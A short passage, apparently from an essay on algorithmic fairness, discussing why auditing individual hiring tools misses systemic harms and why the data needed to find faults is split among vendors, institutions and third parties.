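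Still, some faults can't be traced to any one product or manager. Even if every hiring product treated its own applicants alike and every manager used it sensibly, shop workers might face such tests repeatedly while software engineers rarely did. Inspecting each product and manager separately would reveal nothing to repair. Repairs can also help preserve an institution that people ought to replace, although Narayanan admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay larger reforms.

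Finding a fault also takes data that outsiders seldom have. The vendor has the model, the institution has the records of its decisions, and a third organisation may have the outcomes. Wang and colleagues want developers and the institutions that use their tools to have to show that the tools do no harm. To do so, they would have to combine those records, which would also let them see whether the score or the decision needs fixing.
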